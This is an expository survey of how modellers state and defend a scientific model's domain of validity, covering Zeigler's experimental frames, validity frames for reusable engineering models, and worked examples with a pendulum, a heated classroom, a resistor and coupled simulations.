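# Stating where a scientific model can be trusted: validity frames and domains of validity

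## What a domain-of-validity statement says

A scientific model is a simplified description of some part of the world, called the system of interest. It is usually a set of equations or a computer program, and people use it in place of the system itself. Every model leaves something out, so each one is accurate enough for some questions under some conditions and misleading elsewhere. A model's domain of validity is the set of conditions under which it is accurate enough. Aerospace engineers, nuclear safety analysts and simulation builders have worked for decades on how to write down and defend that set, and their methods differ.

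Calling a model "valid" and stopping there leaves out most of what a user needs. The user has to name a property of interest, meaning the quantity or behaviour that the model is supposed to predict, and a tolerance, meaning the largest error in that property that the user will accept. Only then does it make sense to ask under which conditions the model is good enough. Write c for a particular set of conditions (a temperature, a speed, a load), M(c) for the model's value of the property, S(c) for the system's actual value, and ε for the tolerance. The domain of validity is then

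D(ε) = { c : |M(c) − S(c)| ≤ ε }

or, in words, all the conditions for which the difference between model and system is at most the tolerance. Where the tolerance is a percentage, the difference is divided by S(c) first.

A domain-of-validity statement can also fix the conditions and give the worst error within them. *Foundations of Validating Reusable Behavioral Models in Engineering Design Problems* (Malak and Paredis, 2004) defines a "validity description" as a formal statement of an upper bound on a model's inaccuracy over a set of conditions. Widening the conditions can never lower that bound, because the larger set still includes the worst case from the smaller one. Claiming a narrow domain therefore keeps the model accurate but means people can seldom use it, while a broad domain may make it too inaccurate to be useful. Malak and Paredis advise erring on the side of overstating the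 error, since users generally can't find out that the true error is larger than the stated one.

### The small-angle pendulum

The pendulum of introductory physics illustrates all of this with little mathematics. A weight on a rod of length L obeys the equation θ″ + (g/L) sin θ = 0, where θ is the angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity. That equation has no solution in elementary functions, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ, which is nearly equal to it when θ is small and in radians. The simplified equation gives a period of T₀ = 2π√(L/g), which does not depend on the size of the swing.

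Wider swings of a pendulum take longer. Bernoulli worked out the leading correction in 1749: for a swing that starts at angle θ₀, the period is about T₀(1 + θ₀²/16), where T₀ is the period given by the textbook formula. The relative error of the textbook formula is therefore about θ₀²/16, so a tolerance of ε permits swings of up to about 4√ε radians. For a tolerance of 1% that is 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, and for 0.1% it is about 7 degrees. The same model of the same pendulum therefore has a different domain of validity depending on the accuracy the user needs. The exact period supports these figures. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, found that the error passes 0.1% at 7 degrees and 0.5% at 16 degrees, and reaches 15.3% at 90 degrees. They chose 0.1% as their benchmark because it is the typical experimental error with a stopwatch.

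The boundary also depends on the property of interest. Cook (2026), in *How nonlinearity affects a pendulum*, took a swing of 60 degrees, where the true period is 7.32% longer than T₀. When he stretched the textbook solution by that amount and plotted it over the true motion, the two curves differed by less than the width of the line. At 60 degrees, then, the textbook solution is a good model of the swing's shape but not of its timing. The limit is stricter still for predicting where the weight will be in ten minutes. Even at 7 degrees, the textbook solution drifts by about a thousandth of a cycle on each swing, so after 250 swings (a little over eight minutes for a pendulum one metre long) it puts the weight at the end of its arc when the weight is really at the bottom.

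The figure of 7 degrees rests on the term θ₀²/16, which measures the difference between two equations, and a real pendulum obeys neither exactly. Lima and Arun saw air damping distort the measured periods at amplitudes above 35 degrees. They also found that nylon cords stretch and vibrate on large swings, so they used a lead cylinder hanging from sewing thread. Past 90 degrees, a cord goes slack and the weight leaves its circular path. A complete statement would therefore have to limit air resistance and the stretch of the cord as well as the angle, although neither air resistance nor stretch appears in the formula.

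Malak and Paredis illustrate the same point with Newton's second law. They treat F = ma as a simplification of a fuller law that has one more term, the rate of change of mass multiplied by velocity. Dropping this term is harmless as long as it stays small, so the domain has to bound both the rate of change of mass and the velocity, neither of which appears in F = ma. They also concede that the error bound is relative to the fuller law, which itself fails near the speed of light.

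### True, tested, declared and used

People often say "the model's range" when they could mean any of four things.

- The *true domain* is the set D(ε) defined above. Nobody ever knows it completely, because that would take a measurement of the real system under every condition.
- The *tested conditions* are those at which someone has actually compared the model with the system.
- The *declared domain* is what the model's makers claim in writing. It may be larger or smaller than the true one.
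- The *domain of use* is the set of conditions in which somebody applies the model.

All four domains can differ in a physics class. Cook imagines an instructor who, when a student asks how small a pendulum's angle has to be, makes up the answer "less than 10 degrees", which is a declared domain. The error in the period at 10 degrees is about 0.19%, so this limit is stricter than necessary for a student who accepts 1% error and too loose for one who needs 0.1%. The limit may not be based on any tests. As for the domain of use, Lima and Arun remark that measurements in undergraduate laboratories rarely keep to swings as small as 7 degrees.

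A careful user wants the domain of use to lie inside the declared domain, and the declared domain to lie inside the true one. The first condition can be checked against the document. The second is much harder to check, because tests cover a finite number of points and the claim covers a region. In *Modelling and Simulation Concepts*, Vangheluwe (2001) gives the example of a model on which water boils at 100 °C. Experiments in open pots at sea level will agree with it, but it fails when the lid is closed or the pot is on a mountain. Agreement raises confidence without proving validity, whereas one clear mismatch refutes the model under the conditions where it occurred. Vangheluwe's advice after a mismatch is to keep the model, narrow the conditions (constant pressure of one atmosphere) and try to extend the model to cover the failure. The pendulum allows both remedies. A user can stay below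 7 degrees, or can add Bernoulli's correction and, according to Lima and Arun, keep the error within 0.1% up to 41 degrees.

Large organisations write rules to keep these domains apart. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines a model's "permissible use" as the purposes for which it is formally allowed, and its "actual use" as the purpose and conditions for which people are using it or did use it. In the accompanying handbook (NASA, 2026), the analyst compares the proposed use with the permissible use before running the model. If the proposed use goes further, the project must either scale it back or proceed at risk. The second option exists because NASA builds one-of-a-kind systems that it can seldom test fully in their operating environment, so its engineers often need answers about conditions that no test has covered.

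### Verification, validation, calibration

Verification checks that a computer program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation compares the model with the real system or an acceptable stand-in. Cook's pendulum plots include a small failure of verification. He first used a numerical solver to plot the difference between the true motion and the stretched textbook solution, and later found that part of the difference was the solver's error. When he used the exact solution instead, the difference fell by about half. NASA recommends verifying before validating because an analyst who skips verification may blame the model for a bug in the code, or may accept a model with undetected errors.

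Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, holds that the modeller must specify the model's purpose, performance criteria and context before validation starts. He holds that passing means the model is acceptable for its intended use, not that its underlying theory is true. NASA also wants the performance criteria set in advance, so that the results do not influence what counts as acceptable.

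Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until it agrees better with measurements. It is legitimate and often unavoidable, but better agreement is weak evidence that the model will be accurate under other conditions. Suppose a student times a pendulum swinging at 60 degrees and adjusts the length L in the textbook formula until the period comes out right. The fitted length will be about 15% too long. The formula now matches at 60 degrees but is wrong by about 7% for small swings, where it used to be very accurate. NASA warns that in flight simulations, too, a change that improves the match in one scenario can worsen it in others, and suggests holding back part of the data to check the calibration.

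Interpolation means using a model between the conditions at which it was tested or fitted, and extrapolation means using it beyond them. Interpolation is usually safer, but it still relies on the assumption that the error does not jump between tested points. NASA calls a single successful comparison "point validation" at best, and asks for tests across the range of inputs to validate a region. With several inputs, it can be hard to say what lies inside the region. For example, testing a model once at high temperature and once at high pressure does not test it under both conditions together.

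It is easy to extrapolate by accident because a model generally keeps producing numbers when it is no longer accurate. The textbook pendulum formula gives the same period for a swing of 5 degrees as for one of 170. Oren (1981), in *Concepts and Criteria to Assess Acceptability of Simulation Studies*, complained that almost no simulation models of the time checked whether their inputs were admissible. NASA's handbook now recommends building such checks into the code. However, these checks only cover quantities that the program receives, so they can't flag a large swing if the program uses the pendulum formula, which doesn't include amplitude.

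### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of this language goes back to *Terminology for model credibility* (1979), a two-page list of definitions by the Society for Computer Simulation's Technical Committee on Model Credibility. The committee's members came from fields including aerospace, forestry and maritime studies, and they wanted people who build simulations and people who might use them to understand each other. They defined the "domain of applicability" as the prescribed conditions for which a computerized model has been tested, compared with reality "to the extent possible", and judged suitable for use. The "range of accuracy" is the demonstrated agreement between the model and reality within that domain. Validation means substantiating that the model, within its domain of applicability, is accurate enough for the intended application. The committee also wanted every model to come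 with a document that describes its purpose, equations, program, domain and accuracy, reports the tests that support them, and discusses whether those tests were adequate.

The definition of validation caught on, and Sargent treats it as the usual one in *Tutorial on validation and verification of models*. Its weakness is that "domain of applicability" doesn't separate the conditions tested from the conditions somebody judged suitable, which can be very different. The list also didn't end the confusion over words. In *Validity is a Matter of Confidence*, Lane still found modellers asking for models that were "credible", "plausible", "trustworthy" or "useful", with little clarity about what makes a model valid.

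Oren's 1981 paper placed the question within a wider scheme for judging simulation studies, covering their data, programs and experiments as well as their models. He stressed that a model valid under one set of experimental conditions need not be valid under another. He also distinguished replicative validity, a match with data already collected, from predictive validity, a match with data yet to come. He adopted the simulation researcher M. S. Elzas's division of systems by how far their models can be validated. An industrial process is repeatable, so engineers can run controlled experiments on it. The weather recurs, so forecasters can wait for more cases. A climate or a national economy has a single history, and Elzas thought a model of one could not be validated, and could be trusted only to the extent that the same techniques had worked on the other kinds of system. This view may be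 too pessimistic, since parts of a unique system are often repeatable, but the division does show which models' declared domains will have the least evidence to support them.

Domains of validity matter for recent proposals to prove that an AI system's actions will have only acceptable effects. Such a proof is about a mathematical model of the world, so it applies to the world itself only under conditions where the model holds.

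The evidence for a declared domain varies from field to field. Bernard Zeigler's theory of experimental frames provides a formal way to write down the conditions, and validity frames add a record of how modelers established them. Some ranges follow from physics, as the pendulum's does, and others only reflect the range of the data used to fit a formula. Reactor engineers rely on experiments at reduced scale, and specialists in nuclear criticality safety compare each new application with a library of benchmark experiments. For surrogates, which are fast approximations of slower simulations, the evidence is largely statistical. Operators of digital twins, which are models updated with measurements from one particular machine, can keep checking the model while the machine runs. Accident investigations provide evidence about models that people used outside their range. Learned world models, which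 predict how a robot's or a vehicle's actions will change its surroundings, are the newest case, and developers have begun to test their predictions against what happens when the real machine acts.

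## Experimental frames: the formal theory

A domain of validity is a set of conditions, and someone has to write those conditions down precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a given experiment meets them. Bernard Zeigler, a systems theorist at the University of Arizona, proposed a way of doing this in 1976 and expanded it in 1984. Zeigler, Muzy and Kofman (2019), in *Theory of Modeling and Simulation*, the third edition of the 1976 book, build the theory from four entities:

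- The *source system* is the system of interest, real or artificial, regarded as a source of data.
- The *experimental frame* specifies the conditions under which someone observes the system or experiments with it.
- The *model* is a set of instructions for generating data like the system's.
- The *simulator* is whatever carries out those instructions, such as a computer, a network of computers or a person with a pencil.

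Validity is a relation between a model, a system and an experimental frame. A model is valid in a frame if no experiment within that frame could distinguish it from the system, up to a tolerance. Simulator correctness is a relation between a simulator and a model. A simulator is correct if, given the model's starting state and inputs, it always produces the outputs that the model specifies. Validation checks validity, and verification checks simulator correctness.

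The frame also matters for the simulator. Zeigler points out in *Components of a Theory of Modeling and Simulation* that a numerical approximation can be acceptable in one frame and cause too much error in another. A simulation that advances in five-minute steps may be fine for a room that takes hours to warm up, but it is too coarse for a thermostat that switches every minute.

### The frame as a list and as a device

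People write frames to turn a purpose into conditions, so one system can have many frames. Zeigler and his co-authors compare two uses of a forest-fire model. Firefighters want a detailed map of where a fire will be in about five hours, given today's fuel, wind and terrain. Land-use planners want to know how wide a firebreak must be to keep the chance of houses catching fire below 0.1%. The planners need a model that covers a larger area and a range of possible weather, but in less detail. For them, the output of a run can be as simple as whether the fire reached the houses. A model might rank firebreaks correctly without accurately predicting the spread of any one fire.

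As a written specification, a frame lists the input, output and control variables, with the limits on each. The control variables are the ones an experimenter watches to decide whether a run counts. The same frame can also be a working device with three parts. A *generator* supplies inputs to the system, an *acceptor* monitors whether the run stays within the frame's conditions, and a *transducer* turns the raw outputs into the quantity of interest. An engineer can attach the same device to the real system and to the model, and compare the results.

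Wainer (2009), in *An Introduction Modeling and Simulation Concepts*, introduces frames with the example of arranging desks in a classroom to save on heating. A simpler question is how long before lessons the caretaker must switch on the heater. One possible frame for this question is as follows.

| Part of the frame | Heated classroom |
|---|---|
| Input variables | Heater power, outdoor temperature |
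| Output variable | Average air temperature |
| Control variables | Windows open or shut, number of people inside, outdoor temperature |
| Generator | Turns the heater to 3 kW when the room is at 10 °C |
| Acceptor | Rejects the run if a window opens, if more than two people are inside, or if the outdoor temperature leaves the range −5 to 10 °C |
| Transducer | Reports the time taken for the average to reach 20 °C |
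| Tolerance | 10 minutes |

A simple model for this frame has a single temperature T:

C dT/dt = P − K(T − T_out)

Here C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, P is the heater's power, K is the heat loss per degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and T_out is the outdoor temperature. With C = 1 MJ per degree, K = 100 W per degree and T_out = 0 °C, the model predicts that the room will warm towards 30 °C and pass 20 °C after about 1 hour 56 minutes. With T_out = −5 °C, the predicted time is 3 hours 3 minutes. If the real room takes 2 hours 3 minutes on a morning at 0 °C, the model has passed one test. The model is valid in the frame if it passes on every morning that the acceptor would allow.

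The acceptor limits the number of people because a seated person gives off roughly 100 W, so a class of thirty heats the room about as much as the heater does. The model contains neither people nor windows, so in simulation the acceptor can check only the outdoor temperature. Its other conditions matter only when someone attaches it to the real room.

When the model contains the relevant variable, the acceptor can be a line of code. Zeigler (2019), in *Introduction to Iterative System Computational Foundations and DEVS*, describes a simulated exchange of greetings that the acceptor stops if both people are speaking, or both listening, at the same time. This code can contain errors. Vangheluwe describes a frame for a mass on a spring that allows the mass to move up to 10% of the spring's rest length from its resting position, but the assertion in his code uses 1%. It also tests only whether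 the spring is too long, so a spring squashed to half its length would pass.

### When a frame applies to a model

A model can be valid in a frame only if the frame *applies to* it, meaning that the experimenter can enforce the frame's conditions in the model. The model is then said to *accommodate* the frame. Wainer's example of a mismatch is trying to find students' average weight from equations for heat flow. Applicability does not guarantee validity, because a model can have all the right variables and still get every value wrong.

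One frame is *derivable from* a second if every model that accommodates the second also accommodates the first. In the classroom, a frame that records only the average temperature is derivable from one that records the temperature at every desk, because the average can be computed from the desk readings. A frame limited to mild mornings is derivable from one that covers all weather. Derivability is only a partial ordering, because some frames are not comparable. For example, a frame that records desk temperatures and one that records the carbon dioxide level are not comparable, because neither quantity can be computed from the other.

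This ordering is useful to anyone who keeps a library of models. Zeigler and his co-authors give each model a *scope frame*, the least restrictive conditions under which anyone can experiment with it. Another frame applies to the model exactly when it is derivable from the scope frame, so the library needs to store only one frame per model and check whether other frames are derivable from it. Zeigler and Sarjoughian (2002) explain in *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V of Large Scale Complex Simulation* that a valid model is also easier to find for a more restrictive frame, because the model has to match less of the system's behavior.

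If a model agrees exactly with the system in a detailed frame, it also agrees in any frame derived from it, but agreement within a tolerance may not carry over. Suppose the classroom model is always within half a degree of the real temperature. Around 20 °C the room warms at 3.6 degrees an hour, so a half-degree error shifts the predicted time of reaching the target by about 8 minutes, which is within the tolerance for time. If the target were 29 °C, near where the temperature levels off, the same error could shift the predicted time by more than an hour.

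### Replicative, predictive and structural validity

The theory has three grades of validity, which differ in how much of the system the model has to match. *Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts* (Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim, 2000) describes a forest in which lightning is an input and smoke an output. The same bolt can start a large, growing fire or one that soon dies out, depending on whether the vegetation is dry or moist.

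*Replicative validity* requires the model to have the same pairs of inputs and outputs as the system. A forest model with this property can produce both smoke records, but its user may not know which to expect. *Predictive validity* also requires that the user can put the model into a state that corresponds to the forest's, such as "dry and unburned", and get the right record for any bolt. *Structural validity* requires the model to change in the same way as the system, state by state or component by component. For example, if a bolt causes no major fire in a wet forest but dries out the vegetation, so that a second bolt starts one, a structurally valid model has to include the drying.

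The weakest grade of validity, unlike Oren's replicative validity, covers all the experiments possible within the frame and not only the data already collected, so no finite series of tests can establish it. Structural validity is even harder to establish, because many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Observations can rule out a mechanism, but identifying the right one requires extra assumptions. A very detailed model can still be badly wrong if its parts work differently from the real ones.

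### Replacing a detailed model with a simple one

Detailed models soon become unmanageable. If a model has n components with m possible states each, there are mⁿ combinations, so thirty desks with ten temperature levels each give 10³⁰. Zeigler and his co-authors therefore treat modelling as simplification that preserves validity. They compare a *base model*, which is valid in more frames but takes more computation to run, with a *lumped model*, which merges or omits some of the detail but may be just as valid in a particular frame.

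The test for this is a *homomorphism*, a rule h that assigns a lumped state to every base state and satisfies two conditions:

h(δ(q, x)) = δ′(h(q), x)

λ(q) = λ′(h(q))

Here q is a state of the base model, x is an input, δ gives the next state and λ gives the output. The primes mark the lumped model's versions. Under the first condition, advancing the base model and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then advancing the lumped model. Under the second, corresponding states give the same output. So if the two models start in corresponding states, the first condition keeps them in corresponding states after any sequence of inputs, and the second makes their outputs equal.

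The number of states a model needs depends on the frame. For example, a clock counts the hours from 0 to 11 and then starts again. If the user only wants to know whether the hour is odd or even, a model with two states is enough, because odd and even hours always alternate. If the user wants to know whether the hour is in the first half of the cycle (0 to 5) or the second (6 to 11), there are still only two possible answers, but two states are not enough, because the hour after 3 is still in the first half while the hour after 5 is in the second.

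A standard procedure finds the smallest model that works. It starts by grouping states that have the same output, then splits any group whose members move to different groups, and repeats until no group needs splitting. For the odd-or-even question, it stops at once. For the question about halves, it first splits 5 and 11 from their groups, then 4 and 10, and after five rounds each of the twelve hours is in its own group. A yes-or-no question can therefore require the whole base model. Zeigler and his co-authors set an exercise to show that the workable groupings of a counter correspond to the factors of its length. Since 7 is prime, a counter for the days of the week has no useful simplification.

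### The classroom with two zones

The same test shows when one temperature is enough for the classroom. Take as the base model a room with two zones, one by the windows and one by the inner wall:

c dT₁/dt = p₁ + k(T₂ − T₁) − a₁(T₁ − T_out)

c dT₂/dt = p₂ + k(T₁ − T₂) − a₂(T₂ − T_out)

Each zone has its own heating p and its own rate of heat loss a, and k measures how readily heat passes between the zones. The lumping rule h replaces T₁ and T₂ with their average. Adding the two equations cancels the terms with k, because any heat that leaves one zone enters the other. If a₁ = a₂, the rest depends on T₁ and T₂ only through their average, and the result is the earlier model with C = 2c, K = 2a₁ and P = p₁ + p₂. In that case the homomorphism holds however unevenly the heater warms the room.

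If the losses differ, it fails. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, and the window zone loses 80 W per degree and the inner zone 20 W, which gives the same total of 100 W. With both zones at 20 °C, the room loses 2,000 W, and a 3 kW heater raises the average temperature by 3.6 degrees an hour. With the window zone at 24 °C and the inner zone at 16 °C, the average is still 20 °C, but the room loses 2,240 W and the average rises by 2.7 degrees an hour. With those temperatures swapped, the room loses 1,760 W and the average rises by 4.5 degrees an hour. The average alone is therefore not enough to predict how fast it will rise. For linear models like this one, Zeigler and his co-authors reduce the question to three matrix equations. Here, the equation for how the state evolves simplifies to a₁ = a₂.

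Changing the output can also break the homomorphism. If the caretaker wants the coldest desk to reach 20 °C, the average temperature no longer determines the output, even when losses are equal, so the second condition fails.

When the exact conditions fail, a lumped model can still be valid if its error stays within the tolerance. With the unequal losses above, each degree of difference between the zones changes the heat loss by 30 W, or 1.5% of the loss at 20 °C. A fan that keeps the zones within a degree of each other would probably make the single-temperature model good enough. The caretaker could then add "fan running" to the acceptor's conditions.

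### How far the proofs reach

These proofs all compare one model with another. The two-zone room is a simplification that ignores draughts and the heat stored in the walls, and nobody can write down the complete state of a real classroom to check a homomorphism from it. Vangheluwe deals with this by postulating a base model that is accurate in all possible contexts, which is much stronger than the base model in the 2019 book. He defines structural validity as a homomorphism-like mapping from this ideal model to the lumped one. He concedes that the ideal model is hypothetical, that nobody will ever construct it in practice, and that its existence is a philosophical question. A proof that starts from it therefore has a premise that nobody can verify.

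Vangheluwe concludes that assessing a model's validity is "intrinsically impossible", whereas an implementation can be verified rigorously. Validity indeed cannot be proved, but tests still provide evidence about it. For verification, a proof that a simulator runs a model correctly is possible in principle, because both are fully written down. But Zeigler and Sarjoughian judged in 2002 that such proofs were difficult or impossible for large, complex systems. They fell back on extensive testing, using the homomorphism to guide which combinations of inputs and states to test.

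The theory guarantees that the lumped model is accurate if the base model is accurate, the homomorphism holds and the run stays within the frame. This is useful because the conditions are often easier to investigate than the conclusion. Whether one temperature is enough is a vague question, but the caretaker can take a few measurements to settle whether both sides of the room lose heat at the same rate. Evidence that the base model is accurate still has to come from outside the theory.

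### Frames and systems under test

In *Experimental Frame–System Under Test (EFSUT)*, Zeigler (2026) turns the theory into a procedure for choosing and testing models, aimed mainly at digital twins. The "system under test" can be a model, a piece of software or a component of a twin. The analyst starts with the questions that users need answered, defines a frame for each, orders the frames by derivability, and chooses for each frame the simplest model that can answer its question. When a decision takes several steps, the result of one run determines which frame and model to use next.

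Zeigler's main example is a laboratory ecosystem from the entomologist Carl Huffaker's experiments, in which one species of mite fed on oranges scattered among rubber balls and another species preyed on the first. The most detailed frame records the amounts of food, prey and predators in every cell of the array. Zeigler derives coarser frames from it by selecting some of the cells, adding up totals, or replacing counts with categories such as "empty" or "prey-occupied". Four models cover this range of frames, from a detailed base model to one that tracks only how many cells are in each category.

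By the definition in the 2019 book, a model that accommodates a frame also accommodates every frame derivable from it. The base model should therefore accommodate coarser frames too, although Zeigler writes that it accommodates only the most detailed ones. His pairing of models with frames makes more sense as advice to use the simplest adequate model.

The frames are also used to test the models. To verify the lumped model, a generator starts it from the same totals as the base model, an acceptor records the prey and predator totals, and a transducer compares these totals over time with the base model's. The base model is taken as the truth in this test, so passing it is not evidence that the lumped model is right about real mites. The validation test compares a different model, the one that tracks the category of each cell, with Huffaker's records of which cells were occupied and how long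 the populations survived. Zeigler describes both tests but reports no results from either, so the example illustrates the method without showing that it leads to better choices of model.

He says the full definition of the method is still in preparation. He calls for ways to derive frames automatically from requirements documents, links to the software that systems engineers already use, and simulation-based decision procedures that work at scale. He also wants formal verification that a frame applies to a model. Until such verification exists, someone has to compare the frame with the model and notice mismatches, such as windows missing from the model.

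## Validity frames: recording where a reusable model holds

An experimental frame sets the conditions for an experiment but does not include the result. Someone who finds a model and a suitable frame in a library still has to find out whether the model passed the experiment. This matters in model-based systems engineering, in which engineers design a machine as a set of linked computer models before building a prototype. Many of these models come from earlier projects, and the people who reuse them often didn't build them.

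The assumptions behind a model are easily lost. Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* that companies often keep experimental data without the assumptions, and that people soon forget why they ran an experiment and under what conditions. In *Reasonable Experiments in Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Cederbladh, Cleophas and colleagues (2025) studied the design of batteries for earth-moving machines, most of which are unique but belong to a larger product family. Engineers there rarely find an earlier experiment with exactly the right conditions, so they have to judge whether a similar one is close enough.

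A validity frame, kept with a model, records the contexts in which the model can replace the real system for stated properties, and how the model's makers established this. Researchers at the University of Antwerp did much of the work on validity frames. *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice* (Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea's development. In 2017, Joachim Denil and colleagues described using validity frames to test a model against the real system and to calibrate it. In 2019, Bert Van Acker and colleagues applied them to physics models that run on small computers inside machines. Engineers often replace a detailed model on these computers with one that needs less computation, and they need to know where the replacement is accurate enough.

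### What a validity frame contains

There is no standard format, and Mittal and colleagues complained that earlier work lacked clear formal definitions. Most versions include the following fields.

- *Properties of interest* are the quantities for which the model can stand in for the system.
- *Influencing factors* are features of the surroundings that can change the model's accuracy although the model does not control them. Biglari and Denil (2023), in *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames*, give the example of a model that predicts the positions of nearby cars on a motorway. It assumes that they stay in their lanes, so a flashing indicator is an influencing factor. In their simulation, the controlled car changed lanes when the car ahead had its indicator off, and kept its lane when the indicator was on.
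- The *range of validity* gives the inputs, parameters and influencing factors for which the error stays within the tolerance.
- *Validation experiments* are the comparisons behind that range, in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.
- *Data* covers the model's inputs and outputs, with their units and limits, and the software or processor that runs it. A different solver or time step can change the error.
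- *Processes* are procedures for calibrating the model and validating it again, so that a user with new conditions can extend the range.

In *Validity Frame Concept as Effort-Cutting Technique within the Verification and Validation*, Van Acker, Oakes and colleagues (2020) write these fields as a file that software can read. Their example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or at a safe distance from the car in front. One entry limits a distance signal to between 0 and 100 metres. Another gives a root-mean-square error of 0.55 for velocity. Because root-mean-square error is a kind of average, single errors can be much larger, so it is weaker than the upper bound that Malak and Paredis ask for. A third entry divides distances into two classes, 0 to 25 metres and 26 to 100 metres, because the safety function behaves differently in each. A distance of 25.5 metres belongs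 to neither class, so software that picks its test cases from the two classes would never test it.

### One resistor, two models

Mittal and colleagues worked through the whole procedure for an electrical resistor that has to operate in hot surroundings. They compared two models. In M0 the resistance is a constant, R₀. In M1 it depends on the temperature T:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))

Here T₀ is a reference temperature and α is the change in resistance per degree, as a fraction of R₀. M0 takes less computation, so an engineer would prefer it wherever both models are accurate enough.

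The researchers applied a voltage to the real resistor, measured the current, and monitored the resistor's temperature with an infrared camera. They divided voltage by current to get the resistance and compared it with each model's value at five temperatures. They chose a tolerance of 0.1 ohms just to demonstrate the method. M1 passed at all five temperatures, while M0 failed at 180 °C and passed at the other four. They inferred that each model is valid between the lowest and highest temperatures at which it passed, which gives 31 to 144 °C for M0 and 31 to 180 °C for M1. The full frame for M0 follows.

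| Field | Entry for M0 |
|---|---|
| Model | R = R₀, with R₀ as the only parameter |
| Property of interest | Resistance, calculated as voltage divided by current |
| Influencing factors | Temperature, supply voltage |
| Validation experiment | Apply a direct voltage, measure current and temperature, simulate the same circuit |
| Measure of error | Absolute difference between measured and simulated resistance |
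| Tolerance | 0.1 ohms |
| Tests passed | Four, at temperatures from 31 to 144 °C |
| Tests failed | One, at 180 °C |
| Rule of inference | Valid at every temperature between two passing tests |
| Range of validity | 31 to 144 °C |

The upper limits of the two ranges mean different things. M0 failed at the next temperature tested above 144 °C, so its true limit lies between 144 and 180 °C. M1 never failed, and its range ends at 180 °C only because no higher temperature was tested. A user who needs a model for 200 °C should rule out M0 but might reasonably test M1. The ranges alone don't show this difference, which is a good reason to record failures as well. Mittal and colleagues call the set of failed conditions an "invalidity frame" and note that earlier work had no such concept.

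Physics gives the rule of inference some support for M0. If M1 were exactly right, the error of M0 would be R₀α|T − T₀|, which grows steadily as the temperature moves away from T₀ in either direction. So if M0 passed at two temperatures, its error would also be within the tolerance at every temperature between them. The same argument doesn't work for M1, because its remaining error comes from effects its formula leaves out.

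The range for M0 doesn't limit the voltage, although voltage also matters because current heats a resistor, which changes its resistance. Van Mierlo and colleagues measured this effect with a nominally 250-ohm resistor in surroundings at 50 °C. They compared the measured current with that from a model based on Ohm's law, which assumed the resistor was as warm as its surroundings. The model was accurate to within 0.001 amperes from 0 to 48.1 volts. (A tolerance of 0.1 amperes also appears in the paper, but this would be about half the current at 48.1 volts.) The maximum voltage depended on the temperature of the surroundings and, for alternating current, on the frequency. The researchers also recorded how fast the error grows beyond the limit, so that a user can judge whether slightly exceeding it is acceptable.

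### Case studies by the Antwerp group

Van Mierlo and colleagues then used these ranges to design a high-pass filter, a circuit that lets high-frequency signals through and weakens low-frequency ones. The filter had to start passing signals at about 460 hertz and work at up to 100 volts and 1 megahertz, in surroundings of 20 to 50 °C. An automated search over possible circuits found a design with one resistor, one capacitor and one inductor. In simulation it matched the requirement almost perfectly, but when the researchers built it, the measurements were far from the simulated results. The current through the resistor was above the simple model's range, and the required frequencies were outside the range too.

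The researchers repeated the search with the ranges as constraints and with more detailed resistor models available. The new design was a more complex filter, and measurements on the real circuit were similar to the simulation. This shows that a range check can catch a real design error. It is less clear what fixed the problem, since both the circuit and the resistor model changed. The study also had no comparison group, such as engineers who used the detailed resistor model from the start without writing any frames. The researchers also did not work out ranges for the capacitor and inductor models.

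The cruise-control study by Van Acker and colleagues aimed to reduce testing effort. Their software used the frames to generate tests for the function that keeps a safe distance, with random inputs within the declared limits and inputs at and near those limits. It also injected faults into a model of the car's dynamics. In the random test, the function's output left its guaranteed range at 80, 490 and 520 milliseconds, so the generated tests can find violations. The paper concludes that frames cut testing effort "drastically", but it gives no measurements to support this. The researchers didn't time the work with and without frames, and they left the savings from reusing tests to future work.

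*Validity frame-enabled model-based engineering processes* (Van Acker, De Meulenaere and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different gap, the lack of guidance on when to write and update frames during a project. In the proposed process, the frames develop alongside the model. Each new variant of the model gets its own frame, and the recorded relations between variants form a library that engineers can choose from. As in the other two studies, the people who proposed the method also demonstrated it, here on a simulation test bench for an F1/10 vehicle, a one-tenth-scale race car.

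### Coupling models

A frame normally describes one component, but engineers simulate whole systems, in which one model's output becomes another's input. To rely on the components' frames, they must at least ensure that each model's inputs stay within its domain of validity. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to automate this for simulations that test automated driving, which can involve too many cases for experts to choose suitable models for each one by hand.

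They express each domain of validity as a *contract* (A, G). The assumption A is the set of operating conditions, and the guarantee G is the accuracy that the model provides under them. The contract for two coupled models is

C₁ ⊗ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

where ∩ means "and", ∪ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The pair provides both guarantees. It needs both assumptions to hold, except that the term with ¬ drops any demand that the models' own guarantees already meet.

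Each test case has a contract too. Its assumption describes the scenario, and its guarantee is the accuracy the test result requires. A set of models is good enough if its assumption covers the whole scenario and its guarantee is at least as strict as the test's. Suppose a test simulates a car braking from 30 metres per second on a wet road, and the stopping distance must be accurate to within 2 metres. A brake model accurate to within 1 metre, but only on dry roads, fails because its assumption doesn't cover the scenario. If several sets of models pass, the software can choose the one that takes the least computation. If none passes, the same algebra gives a specification for the missing model. Braun and colleagues present this as a concept with a small abstract example, and leave open whether it can work with real simulation models.

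A coupled simulation can be wrong even if every model in it stays inside its domain. Suppose one model predicts a car's acceleration to within 0.1 metres per second squared, and another calculates the car's position from that acceleration without any error of its own. If the first model is consistently 0.1 too high, the predicted position is 20 metres off after 20 seconds. Checking whether a model is inside its domain can also mislead near the edge. If a brake model is valid up to 300 °C and the simulated brakes reach 295 °C, the check passes even if real brakes would have reached 305 °C.

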